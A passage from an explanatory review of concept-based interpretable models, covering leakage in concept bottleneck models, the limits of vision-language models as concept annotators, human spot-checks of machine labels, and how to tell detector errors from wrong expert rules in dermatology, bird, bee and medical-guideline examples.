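This rewards f for using corrected concepts and g for putting information the concepts can't supply into the remainder. Only sufficiency follows mathematically, under some assumptions. For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks prefer simple solutions, and that using a concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. The experiments fit this hypothesis. With a strong weight on L_int, the previously unresponsive models improved steadily as he corrected more concepts.

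An intervention also has to leave the extra information in place. It does in a CEM, because the vector c⁺ can carry additional details from the image. In a jointly trained CBM with one number per concept, the correction overwrites the number that holds the extra information.

His result about the weights is the most relevant one for comparing f with an expert's rule. He listed the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the leak-free model. On average, the two lists had 4.3 entries in common, although the hybrid's came from 522 values. Two leak-free models with different random starts had 4.5 in common, while the hybrid without L_int had only 2.0 in common with the leak-free model. So a leaky model can give the named concepts much the same relative importance as a leak-free one. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 26 points of extra accuracy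 suggest that they often do. An auditor could compare the hybrid's main weights with a rule, but couldn't assume that the named concepts decided a particular case.

The argument is strongest when the goal is an accurate model that people can correct, the concept list has known gaps, and training included interventions. It is weaker when conditions change after training, since Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can then seriously undermine interventions. He also sets aside the risk that the extra information consists of spurious cues, such as pen marks, because all neural networks share that risk. That is a fair defence of concept-based models against other networks, but it offers little reassurance to someone who chose a concept-based model to catch such cues.

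Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and they regard CUB's concept list as incomplete. They ask only that developers find the source of the additional accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. The two conditions for benign leakage don't identify that source, because they concern how much information the model passes on and where it stores it. A model could satisfy both and still infer the colour of the tail from the head. Its AUC on class-level labels wouldn't reveal this, so developers would still have to cover the tail and see whether the score changes.

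## Can vision-language and language models replace human annotators?

Better labels for individual photographs would make some of these faults easier to find, but they are expensive. Carefully labelling all 112 concepts in each of the 11,788 CUB photographs would take about 1.3 million judgments, and medical images also require a specialist's time. Many developers therefore use a vision-language model (VLM) to label the images. A concept predictor trained on these labels also learns the VLM's mistakes, and an auditor who checks the predictor against the same labels won't notice them.

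### Labels by similarity and labels by question

With CLIP, the VLM that Mangal and colleagues used, the cosine similarity between a photograph and the phrase "white wing" can serve as a concept label. This similarity has no natural cut-off, since 0.27 might be high for one phrase and low for another. Other models give yes-or-no labels. LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about an image in words, so developers can ask it whether a white wing is present. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes a phrase, draws a box around anything that matches, and gives each box a confidence score.

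In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of building a CBM from such labels: three published methods and a simple baseline of their own.

| Method | Labelling model | What it supplies | How the CBM uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | CLIP | Similarities | As concept scores, with no further training of g |
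| Label-free CBM | CLIP | Similarities | g learns to reproduce them |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | Yes-or-no labels and boxes | g learns the labels, optionally with image crops from the boxes |
| LLaVA baseline | LLaVA-Phi3 | Yes-or-no answers | g learns the answers |

In all four, a linear label predictor then learns from the finished concept scores, as in sequential training.

Developers often have a language model write the list of concepts too, and some of the entries are useless. The bird concepts published with the Label-free CBM include "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and a Mohs hardness of 10, which is a property of diamonds. VLG-CBM's list includes a trackpad or mouse. These entries had passed the methods' own filters. The lists are also long, with 370 bird concepts for the Label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. When Debole and colleagues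 limited all three methods to the usual 112 concepts, the methods identified fewer birds than their developers had reported. This is probably because a longer list carries more information about the species, whether or not its entries mean anything.

### How well the labels match the reference

Debole and colleagues chose three datasets that already had concept labels, so that they could compare the VLMs' answers with those labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of a coloured object in a room. It has 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and the label is whether the object is a red pill. CelebA has 39 concepts for faces, and the label is the person's gender. The third dataset is CUB. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the concepts.

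| Labelling model | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Surprisingly, the models did worst on plain coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic pictures are too unlike the VLMs' training data. The vocabulary may also be part of the problem. It divides objects into eight sizes, from "miniscule" through "slightly big" and "big" to "enormous", and a person who saw a single picture couldn't reliably tell "slightly big" from "big" either. Several of the CelebA concepts, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so a mismatch with the reference isn't necessarily a mistake.

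Grounding DINO's results on CUB, including a precision of 97%, are suspiciously good. The reference labels are almost certainly the usual class-level ones, which matched online workers' judgments of the individual photographs on only 82% of image–concept pairs. About 20% of the reference labels are "present", so the workers' precision against them is roughly 54% and their recall 69%. An annotator that reported only what each photograph shows should get similar figures. Grounding DINO's much higher precision suggests that its labels came from knowledge of the species.

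The prompt for LLaVA would have encouraged this, because it states the class of the image before asking whether the concept is present. The wording appears in an earlier version of the study under the same title (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025). A model that has been given the species can answer a question about the tail even when the tail is behind a branch. The prompt follows the approach of VLG-CBM, so Grounding DINO may have received similar information. On CelebA, the class is the person's gender, and LLaVA apparently received it before every question about lipstick or a moustache. Anyone who wants to use the labels to test a rule should keep the class out of the prompt.

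Debole and colleagues turned CLIP's similarity scores into yes-or-no labels by fitting a cut-off for each concept, using reference labels from part of the test set. A developer who uses CLIP because they have no labels couldn't do this, so CLIP's figures are probably optimistic. LLaVA's recall may be too low, because the program recorded a concept as absent when LLaVA gave no clear yes or no, even after a second prompt.

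All three labelling models are small or old by 2026 standards. Debole and colleagues didn't test larger ones, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, because developers rarely use them for labelling, given the cost. The figures for CelebA and Shapes3d may therefore understate what a current model can do. A stronger model wouldn't fix the prompt, though, and if it has more information about birds, it can guess more from the species name.

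### What the CBMs learned from the labels

Debole and colleagues then trained the CBMs and measured leakage with a score called LEAK. It compares how well the label can be predicted from the model's concepts and from the reference concepts. They first order the concepts by how strongly their reference values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They then train one linear classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ reference concepts:

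gap_ℓ = F1 from predicted concepts − F1 from reference concepts

LEAK = (average gap, with negative gaps counted as 0) / (1 − average F1 from reference concepts)

The concepts used in the early steps should carry little information about the label, so if the model's versions of them predict it well, they must contain extra information. Suppose the classifier receives one, two and then all three of a set of concepts. Its F1 is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with the reference concepts, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 with the predicted ones. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as zero, so the average is 0.133. The average F1 with the reference concepts is 0.667, which gives LEAK = 0.133 / (1 − 0.667) = 0.4. The maximum is 1, for a model whose concepts predict the label perfectly from the first step.

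A second score measures disentanglement, which is high when each concept score carries information about only one concept. A random forest learns to predict the true concepts from the model's scores, and one records how much it relies on each score for each concept. If P_ij is the share of score i's total importance that goes to concept j, and there are k concepts, then

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

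A score's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all k. With four concepts, a score that helps equally with only two gets 0.5. The overall figure is an average weighted by each score's importance. Disentanglement doesn't measure whether each score predicts the right concept, so a model that swapped "blue-white veil" and "atypical vessels" throughout could still be perfectly disentangled.

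The table gives the results and the concept AUCs. The AUCs come from *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in which the same group trained nearly identical models. The original study also reports an "AUC", but its values are much lower, such as 0.31 instead of 0.72 for LaBo on Shapes3d. It seems to have measured the area under a different curve, so its values below 0.5 don't mean that a model was worse than guessing.

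| Dataset and model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, CBM with reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Shapes3d, LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CelebA, CBM with reference labels | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
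| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CelebA, Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CelebA, LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CUB, CBM with reference labels | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
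| CUB, LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 |

On CelebA, the three published methods predicted gender better than the CBM with reference labels did, although their concepts were far less accurate. On CUB, the Label-free CBM's concept scores were no better than guesses, yet it identified birds about as well as the ordinary CBM.

The LLaVA baseline has a LEAK of 0.99 on CelebA, which is nearly the maximum. This is less surprising if the prompt revealed the gender, because the answers about lipstick and moustaches would then reflect the gender as well as the face, and g would learn to reproduce those answers.

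The low LEAK values don't necessarily mean that the models leak little information. Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor label accuracy will show little leakage, because it can't predict the label better than the reference concepts do. VLG-CBM's LEAK of 0.06 on Shapes3d is an example, since the model hardly predicted the label at all. On CUB, the class-level reference labels identify the species almost perfectly once the classifier has enough of them. The predicted concepts can hardly do better, so the Label-free CBM's LEAK of 0.01 there doesn't show that its concepts are free of leakage.

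Across 75 trained models, LEAK and label F1 had a rank correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.97 on CUB alone. Concept accuracy and disentanglement correlated at 0.86. But the relation between concept accuracy and label F1 was positive on Shapes3d and negative on CelebA. The 75 models come from only 15 combinations of method and dataset, each trained five times, so the exact correlations are less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. Still, the change of sign between datasets is enough to show that label accuracy can't replace a check of the concepts.

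### Spreading a few human labels over many images

Debole and colleagues suggest waiting for better VLMs, but also asking people to label the concepts that VLMs get wrong. In *Concepts Worth Having*, they try a version of the second idea, called VH-CBM. It uses a VLM only to compute vectors from images, called embeddings, and not to judge whether a concept is present. It assumes that similar images get similar embeddings even when the VLM's answers about single images are wrong.

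People label the concepts in a small number of images. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values from nearby examples, then estimates each concept in every other image. How much a labelled image z′ counts for a new image z depends on the distance between their embeddings:

K(z, z′) = α² · exp(−|z − z′|² / 2ρ²)

The method learns the scale α and the distance ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ, K is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is 1%. If a new lesion has several close neighbours with veils, the estimate is high and fairly certain. If it has no close neighbours, the estimate moves towards an average and the method reports a large uncertainty. This uncertainty is then used to choose which concepts people should label next.

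The table shows the F1 for concepts after people had labelled 340 images. Derma is a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Best VLM-labelled CBM | Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled images | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | Ordinary CBM, all images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
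| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Even the ordinary CBM, with 340 labelled images, did better than the best VLM-labelled model on three of the four datasets. The difference matters most for skin lesions, where the VLM-labelled models had concept AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing, while VH-CBM reached 0.88 with CLIP and 0.92 with DINO.

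DINO (a different model from Grounding DINO) is a vision model trained on images without captions. It did about as well as CLIP, so the improvement evidently doesn't depend on a model that connects images with words. It doesn't always depend on the Gaussian process either. On CelebA and Derma, a linear classifier trained on the human labels with DINO's embeddings did as well as the Gaussian process, so a developer could reasonably try that first.

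The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 lesions a 0.6 probability of having a veil, about 60 of them should have one. VH-CBM's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the ordinary CBM with all the labels. Good calibration helps an auditor decide how a rule should treat a score of 0.6.

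Two of the datasets don't represent the intended use well. Derma's seven "concepts" are diagnoses (types of lesion), and its label is whether the lesion is benign or malignant. The results therefore don't show that 340 labels would be enough for a blue-white veil, which is much subtler to recognise. CUB's class-level labels favour any method that gives similar birds the same concepts. In all four cases, the "human" labels came with the dataset, so nobody has tested the method with a dermatologist who is labelling the images and sometimes makes mistakes.

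### When models also judge the concepts

Some developers let a network find its own concepts and have language models name them. Human annotators would then need to judge whether the names fit, but *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) used models for this too.

Their method attaches small modules to the layers of a language model to turn each text passage into a set of numbers, which are the label predictor's only input. No one specifies in advance what the numbers should mean. After training, a program collects the phrases that push a number furthest in one direction, phrases that push it in the opposite direction, and some example passages. Two language models use this evidence to propose names for the number, and a third chooses between the proposals.

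Ranjbar and colleagues then checked 100 names for each of three tasks (recognising emotions, sorting news by topic and detecting toxic comments). An automated auditor received each name and its evidence, but not the labels associated with the number. It rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. To pass, a name needed at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity. The auditor rated each name three times, and a name was accepted if it passed at least twice.

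| Task | Names accepted | Fleiss' kappa between the three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 65% | 0.67 |
| News topics | 68% | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments | 62% | 0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was lowest for toxic comments, where the evidence for a name often mixed insults with mentions of religion or ethnicity.

The rejected names show that this kind of check can catch real errors. One number was named "Politics", though its evidence was mostly about sport and included "knee" and "Champions League". Another was named "Oil" because some phrases mentioned oil prices, but its examples also covered power shortages and the collapse of an airport building. In a few cases, the name described the phrases at the wrong end of the scale. An expert who trusted such a name would think a high value meant the concept was present when it meant nearly the opposite,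 and a rule tested on that number would have its condition reversed without the expert noticing.

The accepted names are harder to assess, because Ranjbar and colleagues report no human ratings. A kappa of 0.67 means that the automated passes mostly agreed with one another, but they could also agree on a mistake, and language models trained on much the same text are likely to share some mistakes. The auditor also checked only whether a name summed up the evidence that the naming models had used, not whether the number would respond to the same thing in new passages. To test that, people would have to read new comments, mark the ones that contain an insult, and see whether the "insult" number is high for those and low for the rest.

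Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the model uses its named numbers. For emotions, zeroing the ten numbers that most supported a label lowered the label's probability by 0.28 on average, while zeroing ten random ones lowered it by 0.001. So the numbers do affect the prediction. But the drop was larger, at 0.37, in a control model trained without any of the terms meant to make the numbers interpretable. As Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge, a large drop is therefore no evidence that the names are right. They describe the names as aids for inspection, not as ground truth, which seems right until people have checked some of them.

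### Checking a machine annotator with a small human sample

A machine annotator can still save people most of the work if they check a sample of its labels. They should choose the sample with some care, because a random one contains few examples of a rare concept. If 3% of lesions have a blue-white veil, 340 random photographs will include about ten with a veil.

Suppose a VLM has labelled 10,000 photographs and marked a veil in 300 of them. Dermatologists look at 50 of the 300 and confirm 45. The estimated precision is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%, which is good enough for many purposes. To estimate recall, they also have to look at photographs in which the VLM found no veil. If they check 100 of those and find two veils, the 9,700 unmarked photographs should contain about 194. About 270 of the 300 marked photographs should have a veil, so the estimated recall is 270 / (270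 + 194) = 58%. The 95% interval for two in 100 is about 0.6% to 7%, so the recall could be anywhere from 29% to 83%. For a rare concept, checking recall takes many more photographs than checking precision, and reporting only precision may leave out the larger problem.

The dermatologists should work from the photograph alone, without seeing the VLM's answer or the diagnosis, and use the definition of a veil that the expert had in mind when stating the rule. At least two of them should label some of the same photographs, because the VLM's agreement with one person means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. For example, on the X-rays that Rückert and colleagues collected, a VLM with a kappa of 0.55 would be far worse than a person at naming the body region but about as good at judging the direction of the beam.

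To test a rule, the sample also needs to show whether the VLM's errors depend on the label. If 100 melanomas and 100 benign moles have a veil, half of the veiled lesions are malignant. But if the VLM finds 90 of the veils on melanomas and only 45 of those on benign moles, perhaps because it associates the term "veil" with photographs of cancer, the malignant share appears to be 90 / 135 = 67%. The rule "veil → melanoma" then looks considerably better than it is, even though every veil the VLM reported was real. The sample should therefore include enough melanomas and benign moles, with and without veils, to estimate the VLM's error rates separately for each diagnosis.

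It helps to add photographs that break the usual associations, such as lesions that have no blue-whitish veil but are circled in blue ink, or birds with their heads out of the frame. These are too rare to affect an average, so their results should be counted separately. None of the photographs in the sample should have been used to set a cut-off, write the prompt or train the model. Otherwise, the check will partly measure how well the developers fitted the annotator to the test.

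## When cases contradict an expert's rule, what is at fault?

Suppose a dermatologist's rule is that every lesion with a blue-white veil is melanoma. A model gives a mole a veil score of 0.95, but a biopsy shows that the mole is benign. The fault could lie in the rule, which a single counterexample is enough to refute, or in the score, the biopsy result or the list of concepts. Each fault needs a different correction.

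| What is at fault | The truth about the mole | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The concept detector | It has no veil, and the model responded to something else | People look at the photograph and see no veil |
| The concept label | It has a bluish haze that only some dermatologists would call a veil | Independent annotators disagree |
| The outcome label | It is a melanoma, and the biopsy missed it or someone recorded the result wrongly | A second pathologist reads the slide |
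| A missing concept | It has a veil, but also a harmless-looking feature that isn't on the concept list | The dermatologist herself calls it benign when she sees it |
| The rule | It has a veil and is benign, and she would have called it melanoma | Everything else checks out |

### A perfect rule with 80 apparent exceptions

The number of contradictions is weak evidence of which of these faults is present. For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases have both the concept and the outcome, and the other 800 have neither. The rule "concept → outcome" then holds in every case. The detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 90% of the cases with the concept and wrongly flags 10% of those without it.

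| | Outcome present | Outcome absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Of the 260 flagged cases, 80 lack the outcome, so the perfect rule appears to fail 31% of the time. The 20 missed cases also seem to break the reverse rule, "outcome → concept".

If π is the share of cases that have the concept, the share of flagged cases that contradict a perfect rule is

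(1 − π)(1 − specificity) / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)]

The apparent failure rate is much higher for rare concepts. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases had the concept and the outcome, the same detector would flag 18 of them and 98 others, and 84% of the flagged cases would contradict the rule. Improving the sensitivity hardly helps. In the original example, raising it to 100% would lower the apparent failure rate only from 31% to 29%, while raising the specificity to 99% would lower it to 4%.

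### Running the check again on human labels

To tell whether the detector or the rule is wrong, annotators label the concept in the flagged cases, and the auditor applies the rule again using their labels. In the example, accurate annotators find the concept in 180 of the 260 cases. All 180 have the outcome, so the contradictions disappear. If the rule had been wrong and the detector perfect, the first table could have looked much the same. But the annotators would have found the concept in all 260 cases, and the 80 contradictions would have remained.

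Relabelling only the 80 contradictions saves work but favours the rule, because it can remove contradictions while cases that support the rule by accident stay in the count. Suppose the concept is unrelated to the outcome, and half of all cases have the outcome with or without the concept. The same detector again flags 260 cases, of which 130 support the rule and 130 contradict it. Relabelling only the contradictions removes 40 false alarms, so the rule appears right in 130 of 220 cases, or 59%. Relabelling everything gives the correct 50%.

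Human labels contain errors too. If annotators labelled all 1,000 cases themselves and were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, they would produce the same 31% apparent failure rate. Their labels are still useful for checking the detector's. If their errors are independent of the detector's, the two agree that the concept is present in 162 cases that have it and only eight that don't, so the apparent failure rate drops to 5%. But if blue ink misleads both the annotators and the detector, comparing their labels helps little.

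When relabelling is too expensive, an auditor can correct the count with the detector's known error rates. Let q be the share of outcome-free cases that the detector flags. The share that truly have the concept is then

(q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, q is 80/800 = 0.10, which is what false alarms alone would produce, so the estimate is zero. If the detector had flagged 120 of the 800, the estimate would be 0.05/0.8 = 6.25%, or 50 real exceptions. This correction is sensitive to errors in the measured specificity. If the 90% specificity was measured on only 100 images, its 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and the number of real exceptions in the case with 120 flags could be anywhere from none to almost 90. The error rates also have to come from cases without the outcome, since a detector may make different mistakes on benign and malignant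 lesions.

### Ranking rules by the reliability of the evidence

Measured error rates can also help to interpret a single image. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, developed a method called FLUENT that receives a set of expert rules and estimates which one an image satisfies. A classifier predicts the label, and separate detectors mark each concept as present or absent. Every rule belongs to one label, and its score is

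w(r) = p(ŷ | y_r) × Σ_c Π_i p(ĉ_i | c_i) p(c_i)

Here ŷ is the classifier's label, y_r is the label that rule r belongs to, ĉ_i is the detector's answer for concept i, and c_i is a possible true value of that concept. The factor p(ŷ | y_r) is how often the classifier outputs ŷ for images whose true label is y_r. The sum runs over all combinations of true values that satisfy the rule, and the product includes only the concepts that the rule mentions. A rule's confidence is its score divided by the total score of all rules.

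One of the two benchmarks contains photographs of bees in three groups, with one rule for each:

- Bumblebee: fuzzy body ∧ ¬dense leg hair
- Hairy-leg bee: fuzzy body ∧ dense leg hair
- Green metallic sweat bee: pollen on hind legs ∧ green head and thorax ∧ ¬fuzzy body ∧ ¬dense leg hair

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "green metallic sweat bee". The detectors find a green head and thorax but no fuzzy body, no dense leg hair and no pollen, which contradicts the rule for that bee. For one of the networks that Mirhaji and colleagues tested, ConvNeXt V2-L, the detectors were right 98.6% of the time for green, 97.8% for fuzzy, 96.2% for dense hair and 93.2% for pollen, and the classifier was right 95.4% of the time. Fuzzy bodies have a prior probability of about 2/3 and the other concepts about 1/3. If each detector is equally good on present and absent concepts, the concept part of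 the green bee's score is

(0.068 × 1/3) × (0.986 × 1/3) × (0.978 × 1/3) × (0.962 × 2/3) = 0.00156

The 0.068 is the chance that the detector misses pollen that is there. The table gives the full ranking, assuming the classifier's errors split evenly between the two wrong labels.

| Rule | Concept part | Label part | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green metallic sweat bee | 0.00156 | 0.954 | 0.001486 | 87% |
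| Bumblebee | 0.00941 | 0.023 | 0.000216 | 13% |
| Hairy-leg bee | 0.00019 | 0.023 | 0.000004 | 0.3% |

FLUENT picks the green bee's rule and in effect treats the missing pollen as a detector error. On the concepts alone, the bumblebee rule would score highest, partly because it mentions only two concepts, so its score has fewer factors below one and leaves out the green head. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the score can favour shorter rules. Using all four detector answers for every rule would raise the green bee's confidence to 97%.

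But the bee may not be carrying pollen. FLUENT can't reach that conclusion, because it assumes that every image satisfies exactly one of the rules. With the same numbers, a green bee without pollen explains the detectors' answers 27 times as well as a green bee whose pollen the detector missed. Even if nine in ten green bees carried pollen, a bee without pollen would be the more likely explanation (0.1 × 0.932 = 0.093, against 0.9 × 0.068 = 0.061). So FLUENT can estimate which rule fits best if the rules are right, but it can't show that they are wrong. Testing rules with a score like this would require adding "none of these rules" as a candidate.

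### What FLUENT got right and wrong

The other benchmark consists of artificial images with 16 invented concepts, three labels and two rules per label, so the correct rule for each image is known. Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 pretrained networks, and with the best one, FLUENT found the correct rule for 96.7% of the images. Two versions of ConvNeXt V2-L both classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but FLUENT found the correct rule for 93.7% with one version and only 54.0% with the other. The first version's detectors had an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 56.9% for the second's. Someone who knew the label and guessed between its two rules would be right about half the time, so the weaker detectors contributed almost nothing.

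Good detectors can also make up for a poor classifier. One ResNet-50 network labelled only 39.0% of the artificial images correctly, but the label of the rule FLUENT chose was correct for 85.3% of them.

On the bees, the chosen rule's label was less accurate than the classifier's own label for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, the classifier was right on 598 of 600 photographs and FLUENT on 515. FLUENT changed the classifier's label 83 times, and the counts imply that every change replaced a right label with a wrong one. FLUENT's average confidence was still 0.967, so the concepts need checking even when confidence is high. Mirhaji and colleagues measured the detectors' accuracy on selected example images, but in field photographs the legs may be hidden or the pollen absent.

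These results also provide little evidence about whether the bee rules are true. The benchmark uses class-level concept labels, so a green bee counts as having pollen whether or not the photograph shows any. FLUENT therefore counts as correct when it picks the green bee's rule, even for a bee that breaks it.

Mirhaji and colleagues list further problems with the bee experiments. All 600 test photographs were also among the 8,125 that they used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 of them appeared to come from the same observation as a training photograph. For the detectors, 21 of the 577 test entries duplicated a training image for the same concept. The accuracies may therefore be higher than they would be on photographs of new bees. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

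They also say that the chosen rule doesn't describe how the classifier reached its label. The classifier and the detectors are separate, so the classifier could recognise the green bee from the flower it is sitting on while FLUENT cites the bee's green head. FLUENT does show which part of the image a detector relied on. It blacks out one patch at a time and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the concept's score most. This can help a person spot a detector that responds to the wrong thing, though a highlighted patch doesn't prove the concept is there.

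### The same rules with worse inputs

An experiment in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* shows how much apparent rule failure can come from bad inputs. A small language model extracted facts from the records of lung cancer patients, and a program with fixed rules used those facts to choose one of nine treatment scenarios from the guidelines. The researchers compared the program's choices with the scenarios implied by clinicians' treatment plans. They then made the inputs worse in steps without changing the rules.

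| What the rules received | Exact agreement with clinicians' plans |
|---|---|
| Structured facts, with the cancer stage computed by a program | 67.0% |
| The same, with the stage computed by the language model | 65.3% |
| The same, without a separate request to the model about staging | 54.5% |
| A free-text summary and the model's predicted stage | 24.7% |

Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that clinicians ignore the guidelines three times out of four.

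Not every input error changes the rule's verdict, though. When the program no longer calculated the stage, the share of exactly correct stages fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement on the scenario fell by less than two points. Many different stages evidently lead to the same scenario. Similarly, missing one minor criterion on the melanoma checklist doesn't change the verdict for a lesion with six points, but it reverses the verdict for a lesion with exactly three. It makes sense to correct the concepts whose errors change the verdict most often, even if other concepts have more errors.

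The way a system applies a rule can also be at fault. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the correct stage and the same facts to the program and to a language model. The program exactly matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, while the language model reached 59.5% at best, even with the guideline's own entry rules in its prompt. Asking it to reason step by step did not improve this figure.

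Part of the program's remaining 20% may be genuine disagreement between clinicians and the guidelines, and part may come from other wrongly extracted facts. The reference is also uncertain, because the researchers derived the scenarios from the written plans by keyword search, and no clinicians reviewed them independently.

### When the concept list is too short

*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) reviews earlier studies, several of them by Kovalerchuk, in which researchers extracted a radiologist's rules for reading mammograms. The rules used 11 yes-or-no attributes to determine whether to recommend a biopsy and whether to suspect cancer. Asking about every combination of attributes for both decisions would have taken 2 × 2¹¹ = 4,096 questions.

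The researchers needed only about 40 questions because they assumed that the rules were monotone, meaning that an additional suspicious finding never makes cancer less likely. One part of the radiologist's rules combines three attributes as w₂ ∨ (w₁ ∧ w₃). Four questions are enough to recover it:

| w₁, w₂, w₃ | Answer | What follows without asking |
|---|---|---|
| no, yes, no | Suspicious | All three other combinations with w₂ are suspicious |
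| yes, no, yes | Suspicious | – |
| yes, no, no | Not suspicious | The combination with no findings isn't suspicious |
| no, no, yes | Not suspicious | – |

The dialogue took less than an hour. The method would give a wrong rule if one finding could make another look harmless, because it would fill in those combinations incorrectly without asking about them.

The researchers then compared the extracted rules with the radiologist's diagnoses of 30 cases. The rules and diagnoses matched in 18 cases. The other 12 required features outside the 11 attributes, so the list of concepts was too short, and changing the rules alone could not have supplied the missing features. With only 30 cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The comparison also tests only whether the rules reproduce the radiologist's diagnoses, which could be wrong.

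Developers can also look for missing concepts without an expert. One sign is that adding a side channel makes a model much more accurate. A more direct sign is that cases with identical concept values have different outcomes. If ten mammograms have the same values for all 11 attributes and seven show cancer, any rule based only on those attributes will get at least three wrong. Errors in the concept or outcome labels can cause the same pattern, so it is worth checking the labels before adding a concept.

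Kovalerchuk and Fegley also describe a disagreement between the radiologist and rules that an algorithm had found in 156 cases. One statistically significant rule linked the density and volume of calcifications (small calcium deposits) to cancer. The radiologist considered this rule risky without more evidence. The radiologist's version also required the calcifications to have an irregular shape, which the data could not confirm. If nearly all dense, large calcifications in the data were also irregular, both rules would fit equally well, and only cases with dense, large but regular calcifications could show which was right. Some of the algorithm's rules also broke monotonicity and would have classified certain cancers as benign. An expert's rule can therefore reveal a fault in the data or in what an algorithm learned from it.

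### What experts say and what their decisions imply

An expert may also state one rule and follow another. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1960s with a method called policy capturing. They have a person judge many cases described by the same cues, then fit a regression:

judgment = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …

Psychologists compare the fitted weights b, called the inferred weights, with the importance the person claims to give each cue. People often say they use many cues, but a few account for most of the variation in their judgments.

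Suppose a dermatologist says a veil counts twice as much as irregular streaks. Among past lesions with no other criteria, she diagnosed melanoma in 5% of those with neither feature, 45% with streaks and 50% with a veil. The weights inferred from these rates are 0.40 for streaks and 0.45 for a veil, so in practice she treats them almost equally.

Detector errors can produce the same kind of gap. Suppose the outcome in the 1,000-case example is the dermatologist's own diagnosis, and she follows her rule without exception. The concept's true weight is then 1. With the detector's labels, the estimated weight is 180/260 − 20/740 = 0.67, or 0.15 if only 20 cases have the concept. An auditor who saw 0.15 would conclude that she greatly exaggerates the importance of a rare sign, even though she described her practice accurately.

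Correlated concepts cause a different problem. If veils and atypical networks nearly always occur together, her diagnoses can't show which one she relies on. One can ask her about lesions that have only one of the two, or use hypothetical combinations as the mammography researchers did. But she may diagnose a hypothetical lesion differently from a real one, so the extracted rule still needs to be tested on real cases.

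When an expert's stated rule differs from the inferred one, it is best to test both against biopsy results. If the inferred rule predicts them better, she probably knows more than she can put into words, and the stated rule needs revision. If the stated rule does better, she may be applying a good rule inconsistently, and a program that applies it every time could help her.

### An order for the checks

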